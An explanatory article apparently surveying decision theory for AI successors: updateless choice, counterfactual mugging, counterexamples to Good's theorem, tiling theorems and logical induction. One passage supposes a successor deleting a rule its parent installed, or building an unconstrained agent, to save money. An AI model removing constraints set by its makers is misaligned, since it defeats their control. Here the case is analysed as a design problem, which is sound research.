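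In many problems, the theory gives the same answers as ordinary updating. Dai imagines an AI that is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities as it predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. After one red ball, the AI does best to give the next ball a 4/9 chance of being red, and conditionalizing gives the same probability. The AI can work this out by finding the rule for turning past draws into predictions that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

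A commenter under Dai's post restates the idea in terms of a creator and the program it creates. Suppose the creator had enough time and computing power to write a lookup table with the best response to every input. When the program gets an input, it should work out what the table's entry would have been and do that. Another commenter calls this "pass the buck" decision theory.

In the first version of Dai's theory, the agent chose one response at a time, which can go wrong when several responses have to fit together. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that must press a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to its other self pressing red, then red is worth $5r and green is worth $10(1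 − r). It presses red when r is above 2/3, so both selves can end up pressing red because each expects the other to. In 2010, Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses the whole policy at once, which leads it to press green both times. This brings back the problem that a parent or successor can't search through every policy.

### Evidence about the coin

Demski and colleagues also consider a coin that may be biased. At first, every chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Omega tosses the coin a few times as a demonstration, then makes the toss that counts. The successor sees the demonstration, so it can estimate the chance of heads. Should it use this estimate when it decides whether to pay?

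The answer depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose that on tails, Omega asks what the successor would have done *after the demonstration it actually saw*. If the estimated chance of heads is h, paying is worth

(1 − h) × $100 − h × $10

This is positive if h is below 10/11, so the successor should pay below that threshold and refuse above it. It should therefore update on the demonstration, although it still shouldn't update on the final toss.

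In the other version, Omega ignores which demonstration took place. On tails, it pays $100 with a probability equal to the successor's chance of paying, averaged over every demonstration it might have seen. Here the successor should pay no matter what the demonstration shows.

To see why, suppose the demonstration is ten tosses and all of them land heads. With this prior, that has a probability of 1/11, and it raises the chance of heads on the next toss to 11/12. Here is what the parent expects, in advance, from a policy of paying after ten heads:

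| What Omega considers | Expected cost of paying | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstration that took place | 1/12 × $10 = 83¢ | 1/132 × $100 = 76¢ |
| Every possible demonstration | 1/12 × $10 = 83¢ | ½ × 1/11 × $100 = $4.55 |

The cost is the same in both rows, because the successor pays $10 only if every demonstration toss and the final toss land heads. In the first row, the policy earns $100 only if ten heads are followed by tails, which is rare. In the second, it raises the chance of getting $100 by 1/11 whenever the final toss lands tails, even after a demonstration that was mostly tails.

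### When the two kinds of successor agree

A parent need not care whether its successor updates if both kinds of successor would do the same thing. Demski and colleagues give a condition for this. Split the future into *branches*, one for each reading the successor might get. A response to one reading then has to meet two requirements:

- It has a negligible effect on the expected utility of the other branches.
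- It has a negligible effect on how likely each branch is.

If both requirements hold, the other branches contribute the same amount whatever the successor does on this one, so they don't affect which action is best. The same action is then best under the prior and under the updated credences. The coin sensor from earlier meets both requirements, since acting on "heads" changes neither what happens on "tails" nor how often each reading appears. Both kinds of successor earn $35 with it.

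Counterfactual mugging breaks the first requirement, because paying on heads adds $100 to the tails branch. Threats and contracts often break the second. Suppose a customer owes the successor $50, and suing would recover the money but cost $60 in fees. If the debt is unpaid on the due date, an updating successor calculates that suing would lose $10 and doesn't sue. A customer who knows this won't pay. A successor that is known to sue anyway gets its $50 on time, because its response to an unpaid debt makes it less likely to see one.

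### News that destroys insurance

Some information does harm simply because everyone receives it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1971. Suppose two farmers each own a farm, and one farm will earn $100 this year while the other earns nothing. Each farmer is equally likely to get the $100. Both are averse to risk, so suppose each farmer's utility is the square root of his income in dollars.

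If they agree to split whatever they earn, each gets $50 for certain, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.1. If they don't, each has an even chance of $100 or nothing, which has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × 0 = 5. A certain income of $25 would also have a utility of 5, so the agreement is worth $25 to each of them.

Now suppose both farmers learn from a perfectly accurate forecast which farm will fail before they sign. The lucky farmer no longer has any reason to share. Each farmer's expected utility, calculated before the forecast is known, falls from 7.1 to 5, so both would pay to stop its publication. The forecast can't help them in any other way, because neither has a decision to make about his crops. Galanis (2019) shows more generally that public information can't help, and may hurt, when people are sharing risks and their total wealth is certain.

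Good's theorem holds only if the successor has every option the parent had, and the forecast removes one. A parent that owns one of the farms should therefore have its successor sign before the forecast comes out.

Giving the forecast only to the successor doesn't solve the problem if the other farmer knows the successor has it. He would expect the successor to sign only when its own farm was about to fail, so he would refuse. The parent could fix this by binding its successor to sign regardless of the forecast, as long as the other farmer could verify that commitment.

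### When looking is itself evidence

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz collects several other cases in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In the simplest, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel, but if she first learns who the villain is, she would enjoy it less, so she will pick the biography.

Another case is based on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that a highly reliable predictor put in the million only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news, which is taking only the opaque box. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects, which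 is taking both, because the contents are already fixed.

Schwarz adds to Newcomb's problem an offer to look inside the opaque box first. An evidential agent that looks will then take both boxes, because doing so gives it $1,000 more whatever it saw. The predictor knew about the offer and allowed for this, so an agent that looks will almost certainly find the box empty. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends turning down a free and accurate observation, because looking would be evidence that the agent will get $1,000 instead of $1 million. A parent that reasons this way could build the successor without the sensor, or let it look but bind it to take one box.

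Causal agents sometimes avoid looking too. In Schwarz's example, you can take a black box or a white box, and you can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. You think the two cases are equally likely. Without looking, you would take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will conclude that she expected it and take the black box, which is worth only 50¢ by the credences you have before looking. The rain is irrelevant to the payoffs, but looking changes your beliefs about them.

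### Turning down evidence to avoid risk

No predictor is necessary if the parent has a certain attitude to risk. Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with the Allais paradox. Somebody draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and the options pay:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
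| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B, since both are long shots and A pays far more. Most also prefer D to C, because D guarantees $1 million. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't have both preferences, because tickets 12–100 contribute the same amount to A as to B, and the same amount to C as to D. Only the other tickets can make a difference, and on those A matches C and B matches D.

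Suppose that the parent and successor have the popular preferences and the successor must choose between C and D. A free sensor can first show whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, C and D pay the same. If it isn't, the successor must choose between a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. If it would now take the certain $1 million, the sensor has moved it from D to C in the only case where the choice matters. The parent preferred D, so it wants the sensor switched off. If the successor would instead take the gamble, the same problem arises in the choice between A and B, where the sensor would move it from A to B.

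Lara Buchak reaches a similar conclusion in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). She argues that the risk of being misled by evidence sometimes outweighs the possible gain, and that it is then rational to decide without looking for more. In standard theory, the gains from free evidence always make up for this risk, but they may not for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

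One objection is that a bookmaker could exploit such an agent by charging it $1 for *not* telling it about the ticket. Ahmed and Salow report several replies. One is that no bookmaker knows people's preferences this well. Another is that the agent hasn't wasted its dollar. If it had kept the dollar, it would have seen the reading and might have chosen C, so it never had the option of getting D for free. Ahmed and Salow don't take a side on whether the popular preferences are rational.

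Their own proposal replaces "look before you leap" with "make your act depend on the answer to a question". The agent lists every way its choice could depend on the answer, including ways that ignore the answer, and picks the one it now likes best. This can't leave it worse off by its present preferences, since every original option is still on the list. The argument doesn't assume expected utility, only that the agent can rank its options consistently.

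The agent doesn't have to learn the answer either. In one of their examples, someone programs a computer to bet according to what a coin is made of, without ever finding out herself. A parent does something similar when it installs a policy. A parent with the popular preferences could build a successor that takes D whatever the sensor shows, which is feasible here because the policy has only two readings to cover.

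### Should the parent bind its successor?

Those who favour binding point out that both causal and evidential agents refuse to pay when Omega asks, although they would have agreed to beforehand. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an AI system with this inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky, and any successor it builds has the same problem. Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends switching to another as inconsistent in a sense.

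*Dynamic consistency* means that an agent carries out the plan it would have chosen in advance. Hanany and Klibanoff call this the primary justification for Bayesian updating. If they are right, an agent also has less reason to update when doing so would make it abandon that plan. This doesn't show that the agent should stick to the plan, because someone may value updating for other reasons, such as having accurate beliefs about the current situation.

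Others hold that an agent should act on what it now knows, even if agents that do so end up poorer. Schwarz defends this view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticizes a related theory by Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks that in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, it is rational to take both, since that guarantees an extra $1,000. He accepts that most people who do this leave with $1,000, while almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million. On this view, Omega and the predictor reward people for being disposed to act irrationally, but the reward doesn't make the act rational.

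In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered another defense of standard decision theory, arguing that it shouldn't count against the theory if it leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham replies that this principle has surprising implications for other debates and should be rejected.

Much of this disagreement doesn't matter to a parent deciding before the toss. A parent can think that paying Omega is irrational at the moment of payment and still build a successor that pays, because building it is worth $45. Even a causal decision theorist should want this, since the successor's design affects what Omega predicts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* similarly presents the theory's recommendations as a way of "cooperating with your past self" instead of a new account of rational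 choice.

The disagreement also matters when the successor can change itself or build another agent. Suppose the parent takes an updating successor and adds a rule that it must pay. Once the successor sees heads, it can save $10 by deleting the rule or building an agent without it, so the parent must find a way to prevent this. An updateless successor has no such incentive, because it evaluates the deletion using the same prior under which paying was the better choice. This seems to be the best argument for building in updateless choice instead of adding individual commitments.

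But a successor that never reconsiders can go on paying for a long time. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. An updateless agent keeps paying, and by the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a possibility it has known to be false all along. The post suggests that readers will feel less comfortable with this as the weeks go by, and less still if Omega uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin, since the digit could never have been different.

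Someone also has to choose the prior that the successor consults. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* considers commitments dating from when the agent came into existence, or from shortly afterwards, once it knows the basic facts about its universe. The parent's credences when it builds the successor are an obvious choice of prior, but they may leave out possibilities that the successor later discovers.

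### How often such cases arise

A commenter on Nesov's post objected that there could just as easily be an opposite predictor, "No-mega", that rewards people who would refuse to pay. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, and No-mega also offers $100, a successor that pays is worth (1 − p) × $45 and one that refuses is worth p × $100. Paying is better if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. The commenter expected to meet neither being and declined to commit to anything, though he couldn't rule out fallible human versions of both.

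Defenders answer that Omega only makes a common pattern easy to see. Another commenter says the puzzle shows a general need to base decisions on what would have happened otherwise. Debts and deterrence have this structure, and they require only that other people can roughly guess how the successor will respond. LessWrong's entry on the puzzle reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such requests.

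Opinions about the other cases vary as much. Most people have the Allais preferences, so if those preferences are rational, most people have a reason to turn down free evidence in some situations. Schwarz goes further and claims that one assumption of Good's proof *never* holds in realistic cases, because an agent that learns something also learns that it has learned it, so the things it might learn don't form the partition the proof requires. This may be true, but it changes a decision only if the payoffs depend on what the agent knows, as they do for the reader of the crime novel but usually don't for someone reading a thermometer. All these opinions are impressions, not based on a count of real decisions.

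A parent that binds its successor risks someone abusing the policy. A fraud could claim to have tossed a coin and ask for $10 without ever intending to pay anybody. If the parent thinks the being making the offer is genuine with probability g, a successor that pays everyone who asks is worth g × $45 − (1 − g) × $10, which is positive only if g is above 2/11, or about 18%. A reply under Nesov's post recommends committing to pay only in the exact situation he described. The successor then needs good sensors and ordinary updating to recognize that situation.

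## Can the parent trust a successor that also reasons further than it can?

A successor can know more than its parent without having a better sensor. If it has a faster processor or more time, it can work out things that the parent could have worked out in principle but didn't. Good's theorem doesn't cover this advantage, because it assumes an agent that has already finished all its thinking.

### Two ways of not knowing

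*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that runs a known program. Someone might be unsure of the computer's output because she didn't see the coin toss that determined its input, in which case she has to look at the coin. Or she might know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, such as calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. She can settle this by thinking alone.

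Garrabrant and colleagues call the second kind of ignorance logical uncertainty, while Demski and colleagues prefer *computational uncertainty*. Standard probability theory doesn't allow it. Under the theory's rules, if A implies B, then P(A) can't be greater than P(B). If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit too. Good recognized this problem in 1950.

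The usual defence of the rules of probability is that an agent that breaks them is open to a Dutch book. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent just by knowing one logical fact that the agent doesn't. An agent with a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 will sell a ticket for 10¢ that pays $1 if it is. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has already calculated it can buy the ticket and be certain of making 90¢. To be safe from every Dutch book, an agent has to be *logically omniscient*, that is, to know every logical consequence of what it believes.

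This matters for Good's theorem. Suppose acting pays $50 if the digit is even and $10 if it is odd, while not acting pays $20. The parent assigns probability 0.5 to "even". A successor with time to calculate the digit looks as good as one with a perfect coin sensor, so the parent would like to value it at $35.

But the parent's beliefs may be inconsistent in ways it hasn't noticed. For instance, it might assign only 0.3 credence to the successor calculating "even", although a correct calculation gives "even" exactly when the digit is even. Always acting is then worth $30 if the parent values it directly, but 0.3 × $50 + 0.7 × $10 = $22 if the parent averages over the successor's possible results. The first step of Good's proof assumes these two figures are equal. An ideal Bayesian agent can't make this mistake, but it has no use for the successor's calculation because it already knows the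 digit.

The successor also departs from the usual way of extending the parent's beliefs, which is to condition the parent's prior on a reading. Its credence in "even" moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1 without any such reading.

### Why not go back to proofs?

Agents that act only on proofs don't need to be omniscient, so they might seem better suited to this problem than agents that reason with probabilities.

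Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that the devices they need look less suspicious than the ones that get around Löb's theorem. He considers expected utility a better way to understand how agents behave. He would also rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties than make the system prove that each of its actions is safe. He would then check what happens when the assumptions aren't exactly true, which is an advantage because the proof-based approach can't allow for even a rare sensor error.

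Probabilistic results have come slowly, however. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists a preliminary attempt from August 2018, but when Demski and colleagues wrote their tiling theorem for updateless agents in 2025, they knew of no earlier published one. They chose updateless agents because an agent that updates may want to bind its later self, as in counterfactual mugging, and an agent that wants this doesn't tile.

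### Trust by assumption

Their Theorem 1 is about an agent that picks its whole policy at once, and so has no separate later choice to trust. Theorem 2 is about an agent that picks one response at a time, as in Wei Dai's original theory. It shows that, under two assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

One assumption is that only outward behaviour affects the payoff. The other, *Policy Coordination*, is that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each response that policy gives is at least as good as the agent's own response. The red and green button case violates this second assumption. Pressing green both times is the best policy, but an agent that is sure its other self will press red does better by pressing red too.

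The proof removes the self-modification from the agent's policy but keeps the behaviour it would have produced. The new policy is exactly as good as the old one, because only behaviour matters. By Policy Coordination, each response in the new policy is then at least as good as the one it replaces, including the response that replaced the self-modification.

Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with this result. The agent trusts itself only because they assumed that it considers its own decisions good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". The agent never has to think about how its later self will choose.

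### Theorem 3, step by step

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about the same kind of agent, but now the agent reasons about its later choice. Picture a robot that is about to read a perfect coin sensor. Before the reading, the robot can solder its circuits so that it will leave things alone on "heads", or it can take a *plain* action, meaning one that doesn't modify the robot. The theorem needs five assumptions:

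- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation. The response it fixes can't be a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder would be if the robot were going to leave things alone on "heads" anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: take the best combination of a plain action now and a response later. The robot must expect at least as much from "my later response will be whichever one belongs to the best combination" as it would if someone told it which response that was. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)
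- *Action Coordination*: the robot is certain that the later response with the highest expected utility on its own is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the robot is certain that it will choose the response with the highest expected utility, although it may not know which response this is.

Suppose the robot will leave things alone on "tails", and that soldering or pretending to solder wastes $1 worth of time. The proof compares seven descriptions of what the robot might do:

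| | Before the reading | On "heads" | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solders | Leaves things alone because of the solder | $19 |
| 2 | Pretends to solder | Leaves things alone anyway | $19 |
| 3 | Takes the best plain action | Leaves things alone anyway | $20 |
| 4 | Takes the best plain action | Acts, which is the best response | $35 |
| 5 | Takes the best plain action | Makes "whichever response belongs to the best combination" | At least $35 |
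| 6 | Takes the best plain action | Makes "whichever response has the highest expected utility" | Same as row 5 |
| 7 | Takes the best plain action | Not specified | Same as row 5 |

The expected payoff never falls from one row to the next:

- Rows 1 and 2 are equal by Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification ensures that the solder changes only one response, so row 2 has only one response to describe.
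- Row 3 is at least as good as row 2, because pretending to solder is one of the plain actions. Here the robot saves $1 by doing nothing.
- Row 4 is at least as good as row 3, because leaving things alone is one of the possible responses to "heads".
- Row 5 is at least as good as row 4 by Faith in Joint Argmax.
- Row 6 equals row 5 by Action Coordination, since both rows describe the same response.
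- Row 7 equals row 6 by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The robot was already certain that it would choose this way, so mentioning it adds nothing.

Row 7 is simply what the robot expects from its best plain action. So if u is the payoff, then

E_P(u | I solder) ≤ the highest value of E_P(u | I take a), over all plain actions a

The same steps work for anything else the robot could solder into its circuits. For example, if it forced itself to act on "heads", row 1 would be worth $34, still less than $35. The robot trusts its later self because of how that self will choose, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle in a way the other two aren't.

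### Knowing how good a choice will be

Row 4 names the best response, while row 5 only describes it. An omniscient agent always knows which response the description picks out, so it values the two rows equally. An agent with limited computing power may value them differently if it hasn't worked out which response that is.

Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose a certain knight move gives an agent a 70% chance of winning, and no other move is better. The agent must then expect at least a 70% chance from "my best move", even if it hasn't found the knight move yet. If it expects only 60%, it may prefer to hard-wire the knight move, even though it would have chosen that move anyway.

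They regard this as almost a violation of the Vingean principle, since the agent needn't predict its later choice but must estimate the choice's value as well as if it had. The assumption does allow the agent to overestimate this value, so an agent that felt certain of winning would satisfy it. This suggests that the assumption isn't a good description of well-founded trust.

Another weakness of the theorem is that the agent needs credences about its own expected utilities, because row 6 puts one expectation inside another. Paul Christiano and others showed in 2013 how an agent could have such credences without contradiction, but their system is too demanding to run on a real computer.

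The limits on self-modification are also severe. Each modification changes one response and is certain to work, whereas Soares's paper includes a construction that might fail. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax these limits considerably, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change is, because some of its consequences are always still to come. Demski and colleagues describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

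### Which readings the theorem covers

Demski and colleagues begin with a fixed set of possible observations, and the robot doesn't have to know which of them it will get. The seven steps would work for any observation in the set, even if the set contained a billion combinations of readings. A parent can therefore use the theorem when its successor will receive readings that the parent never sees.

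But if the set contains only "heads" and "tails" and the sensor shows "edge", the theorem doesn't apply. The policy assigns no action to "edge", so the parent has nothing to trust or modify. A new kind of sensor causes the same problem if the parent didn't include its readings in the set.

The earlier and later agents also calculate expected utility from the same credences, P. The theorem allows the parent to be unsure of the result of a calculation, but it doesn't cover a successor whose credences improve as it thinks. To handle that case, the parent needs an account of how credences should change through reasoning alone.

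### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues give such an account by treating an agent's credences as prices. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. An agent with credence 0.1 in the sentence will buy or sell the share for 10¢. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly produces proofs. The agent updates its prices every day and tries to anticipate what the theorem prover will eventually prove.

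Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader *exploits* the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is an agent that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient, roughly, if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This is a weaker requirement than being safe from every Dutch book. A bookmaker who has calculated one digit of π can still make 90¢, but no efficient method of finding such bets will keep making money forever.

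Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing collection of simulated traders with limited budgets into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 50¢ on the first day, 25¢ on the second, 12.5¢ on the third and so on, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the total gain stays below $1. Such prices always exist because the traders must respond smoothly to price changes and can't jump from buying to selling.

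This one requirement leads a logical inductor to pick up patterns. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10¢. If it stayed at 5¢, a trader could profit in the long run by buying the share every day.

A logical inductor can also learn to believe a series of true statements long before the theorem prover reaches them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting the rest. A parent whose successor reasons further than it can is in a similar position to Hardy.

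A logical inductor gains a limited trust in its own axioms in the same way. If the axioms are consistent, it becomes nearly certain that no proof below a given length derives a contradiction from them, even when that length grows as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that this holds for proofs of every length, so its trust doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

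The *No Expected Net Update* result in *Logical Induction* is that a logical inductor's credence today approximately equals the credence it expects, on average, to have on a chosen later day. This is the averaged form of the reflection principle, and it has the same weakness, since an agent with a credence of 0.5 in φ could satisfy it while expecting to become certain of φ exactly when φ is false.

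The *self-trust theorem* excludes this case. Put roughly, it is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

A logical inductor's credence in φ, conditional on its later being more than 95% confident of φ, is at least 95%, even if it now thinks φ is unlikely. A related theorem about estimates of quantities between 0 and 1 implies an approximate version of the inequality in Total Trust, the condition under which a parent should hand over every decision.

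The inequality needs a qualification for sentences about the agent's own credences. Let L be the sentence "my credence in L tomorrow will be below 0.5". If the agent supposes that its credence in L tomorrow will be 0.5 or more, it can work out that L is false, so its credence in L on that supposition should be 0, not 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this by replacing the yes-or-no condition that the later credence exceeds p with a number that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around p. The agent then learns roughly what its later credence will be, but not precisely enough to improve on it.

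This theorem is close to what the parent needs, but it has three limitations. The inequality holds only up to an error that shrinks over time, and the known bounds on how quickly the error shrinks are poor, so a parent deciding today can't tell whether its trust is already reliable. The theorem also describes one reasoner at two times, so it doesn't directly apply to a separate successor that runs a different program. Finally, a logical inductor only assigns credences and doesn't choose actions or decide what to think about.

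### Treating a whole set of beliefs as an observation

Demski and colleagues want to combine logical induction with updateless choice, but an updateless agent acts on its prior, and a logical inductor's initial credences can be almost anything. The inductor might start out 99% confident that calculators always get the digits of π wrong. An updateless agent that relied on this prior could ignore its calculator for years.

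They want the agent to treat the results of its thinking like ordinary evidence, such as the demonstration tosses in their version of counterfactual mugging. It would then behave as if it had updated on its calculations unless it had a good reason not to. To apply their rule for when an agent should behave this way, they have to say what the agent observes when it thinks.

When an agent thinks, its credences in many sentences shift, and the sentences it is certain of don't fully describe the change. Demski and colleagues therefore propose treating the complete list of the agent's credences as the observation. A policy would then assign an action to each possible list.

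The difficulty is the length of such a list. If a logical inductor has prices for 1,000 sentences, a sentence stating all 1,000 prices would be much longer than any of those sentences, so it wouldn't have a price. An updateless agent has to average over all its possible observations, but this agent has no credence in any of them.

Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work, suggested a way to assign the missing credences. His method rounds the prices so that there are only finitely many possible lists, and requires that

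P_today(φ) = the sum, over all lists Q, of P_today(tomorrow's list is Q) × (the credence in φ on list Q)

Each day's change of beliefs then counts as conditionalizing on the new list. For example, an agent with credence 0.5 in φ could think its credence tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1.

But the equation also allows the agent to be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. Any change would then have probability zero, and the agent would be no better prepared for it than the parent whose coin sensor shows "edge". Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete because it needs further rules to exclude solutions like this one.

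An updateless agent must also estimate what would happen if it responded to a given list with a given action, and these estimates again involve very long sentences. Demski and colleagues suggest two rules that might help. The first is that the agent's estimate of A + B should equal its estimate of A plus its estimate of B. The second, from Martín Soto, is that if the agent believes something is true in every case, it should believe it about each particular case, however long the sentence that describes it. They conjecture that some version of these rules would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one. Soto and Demski specified an updateless agent of this general kind in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

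### Later attempts to weaken the assumptions

Demski has since tried a different approach. In working notes posted online (abramdemski, 2025), he explains that Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several later drafts.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unrefereed note from 2026, keeps the structure of Theorem 3 but allows for error. It shows that if the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, so that row 5 of the table can be worth up to ε less than row 4, then a self-modification can beat the best plain action by at most ε. This part of the argument is correct, because the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once and no later step makes the error larger. For example, if the robot underestimates its later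 choice by at most $2, it will never see more than a $2 advantage in soldering.

The note then argues that the agent's average error per round approaches zero as it learns, when it repeatedly faces the same decision with the same average payoffs. The agent is a kind of learner that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer described in 2023. It tests hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended choice and a promised payoff.

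This guarantee is much weaker than it may sound. An agent that makes a $1 mistake on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on will have made only seven mistakes after a million rounds. Its average error is tiny, but it will never stop making mistakes. A parent that builds a single successor needs the error to be small on that occasion. The learner in the note also picks both of its responses together, which avoids much of the original difficulty of trusting a choice it will make separately.

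The note's treatment of Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also seems to have a gap. These assumptions require certainty, and the note's proposed replacement is a probability of failure that shrinks on average. This probability must be small even given that the agent takes a particular action. The lemma used for this step applies only if the probability of taking that action stays above some fixed positive number, but the note applies it to every plain action, including those the agent eventually stops taking.

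In these cases, it isn't enough for the assumption to be unlikely to fail. If it fails with probability 0.1% and the agent takes a particular action with probability 0.1%, the assumption could fail every time the agent takes that action. The proof may be repairable, but two of the note's main theorems currently depend on this step.

Another of its theorems avoids the lemma by having the agent explore. The agent tries every combination of plain responses infinitely often, though more and more rarely, and learns the value of each. It doesn't have to solder anything, because Fine-Grained Fairness gives soldering the same value as a combination it has already tried. But it also has to try the disastrous combinations, and the note acknowledges that an agent that acts only once can't use this method.

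These results also all assume that the earlier and later agents share one system of credences. The note leaves open the case where the successor has its own reasoner, and the parent would have to compare two sets of credences that may disagree.
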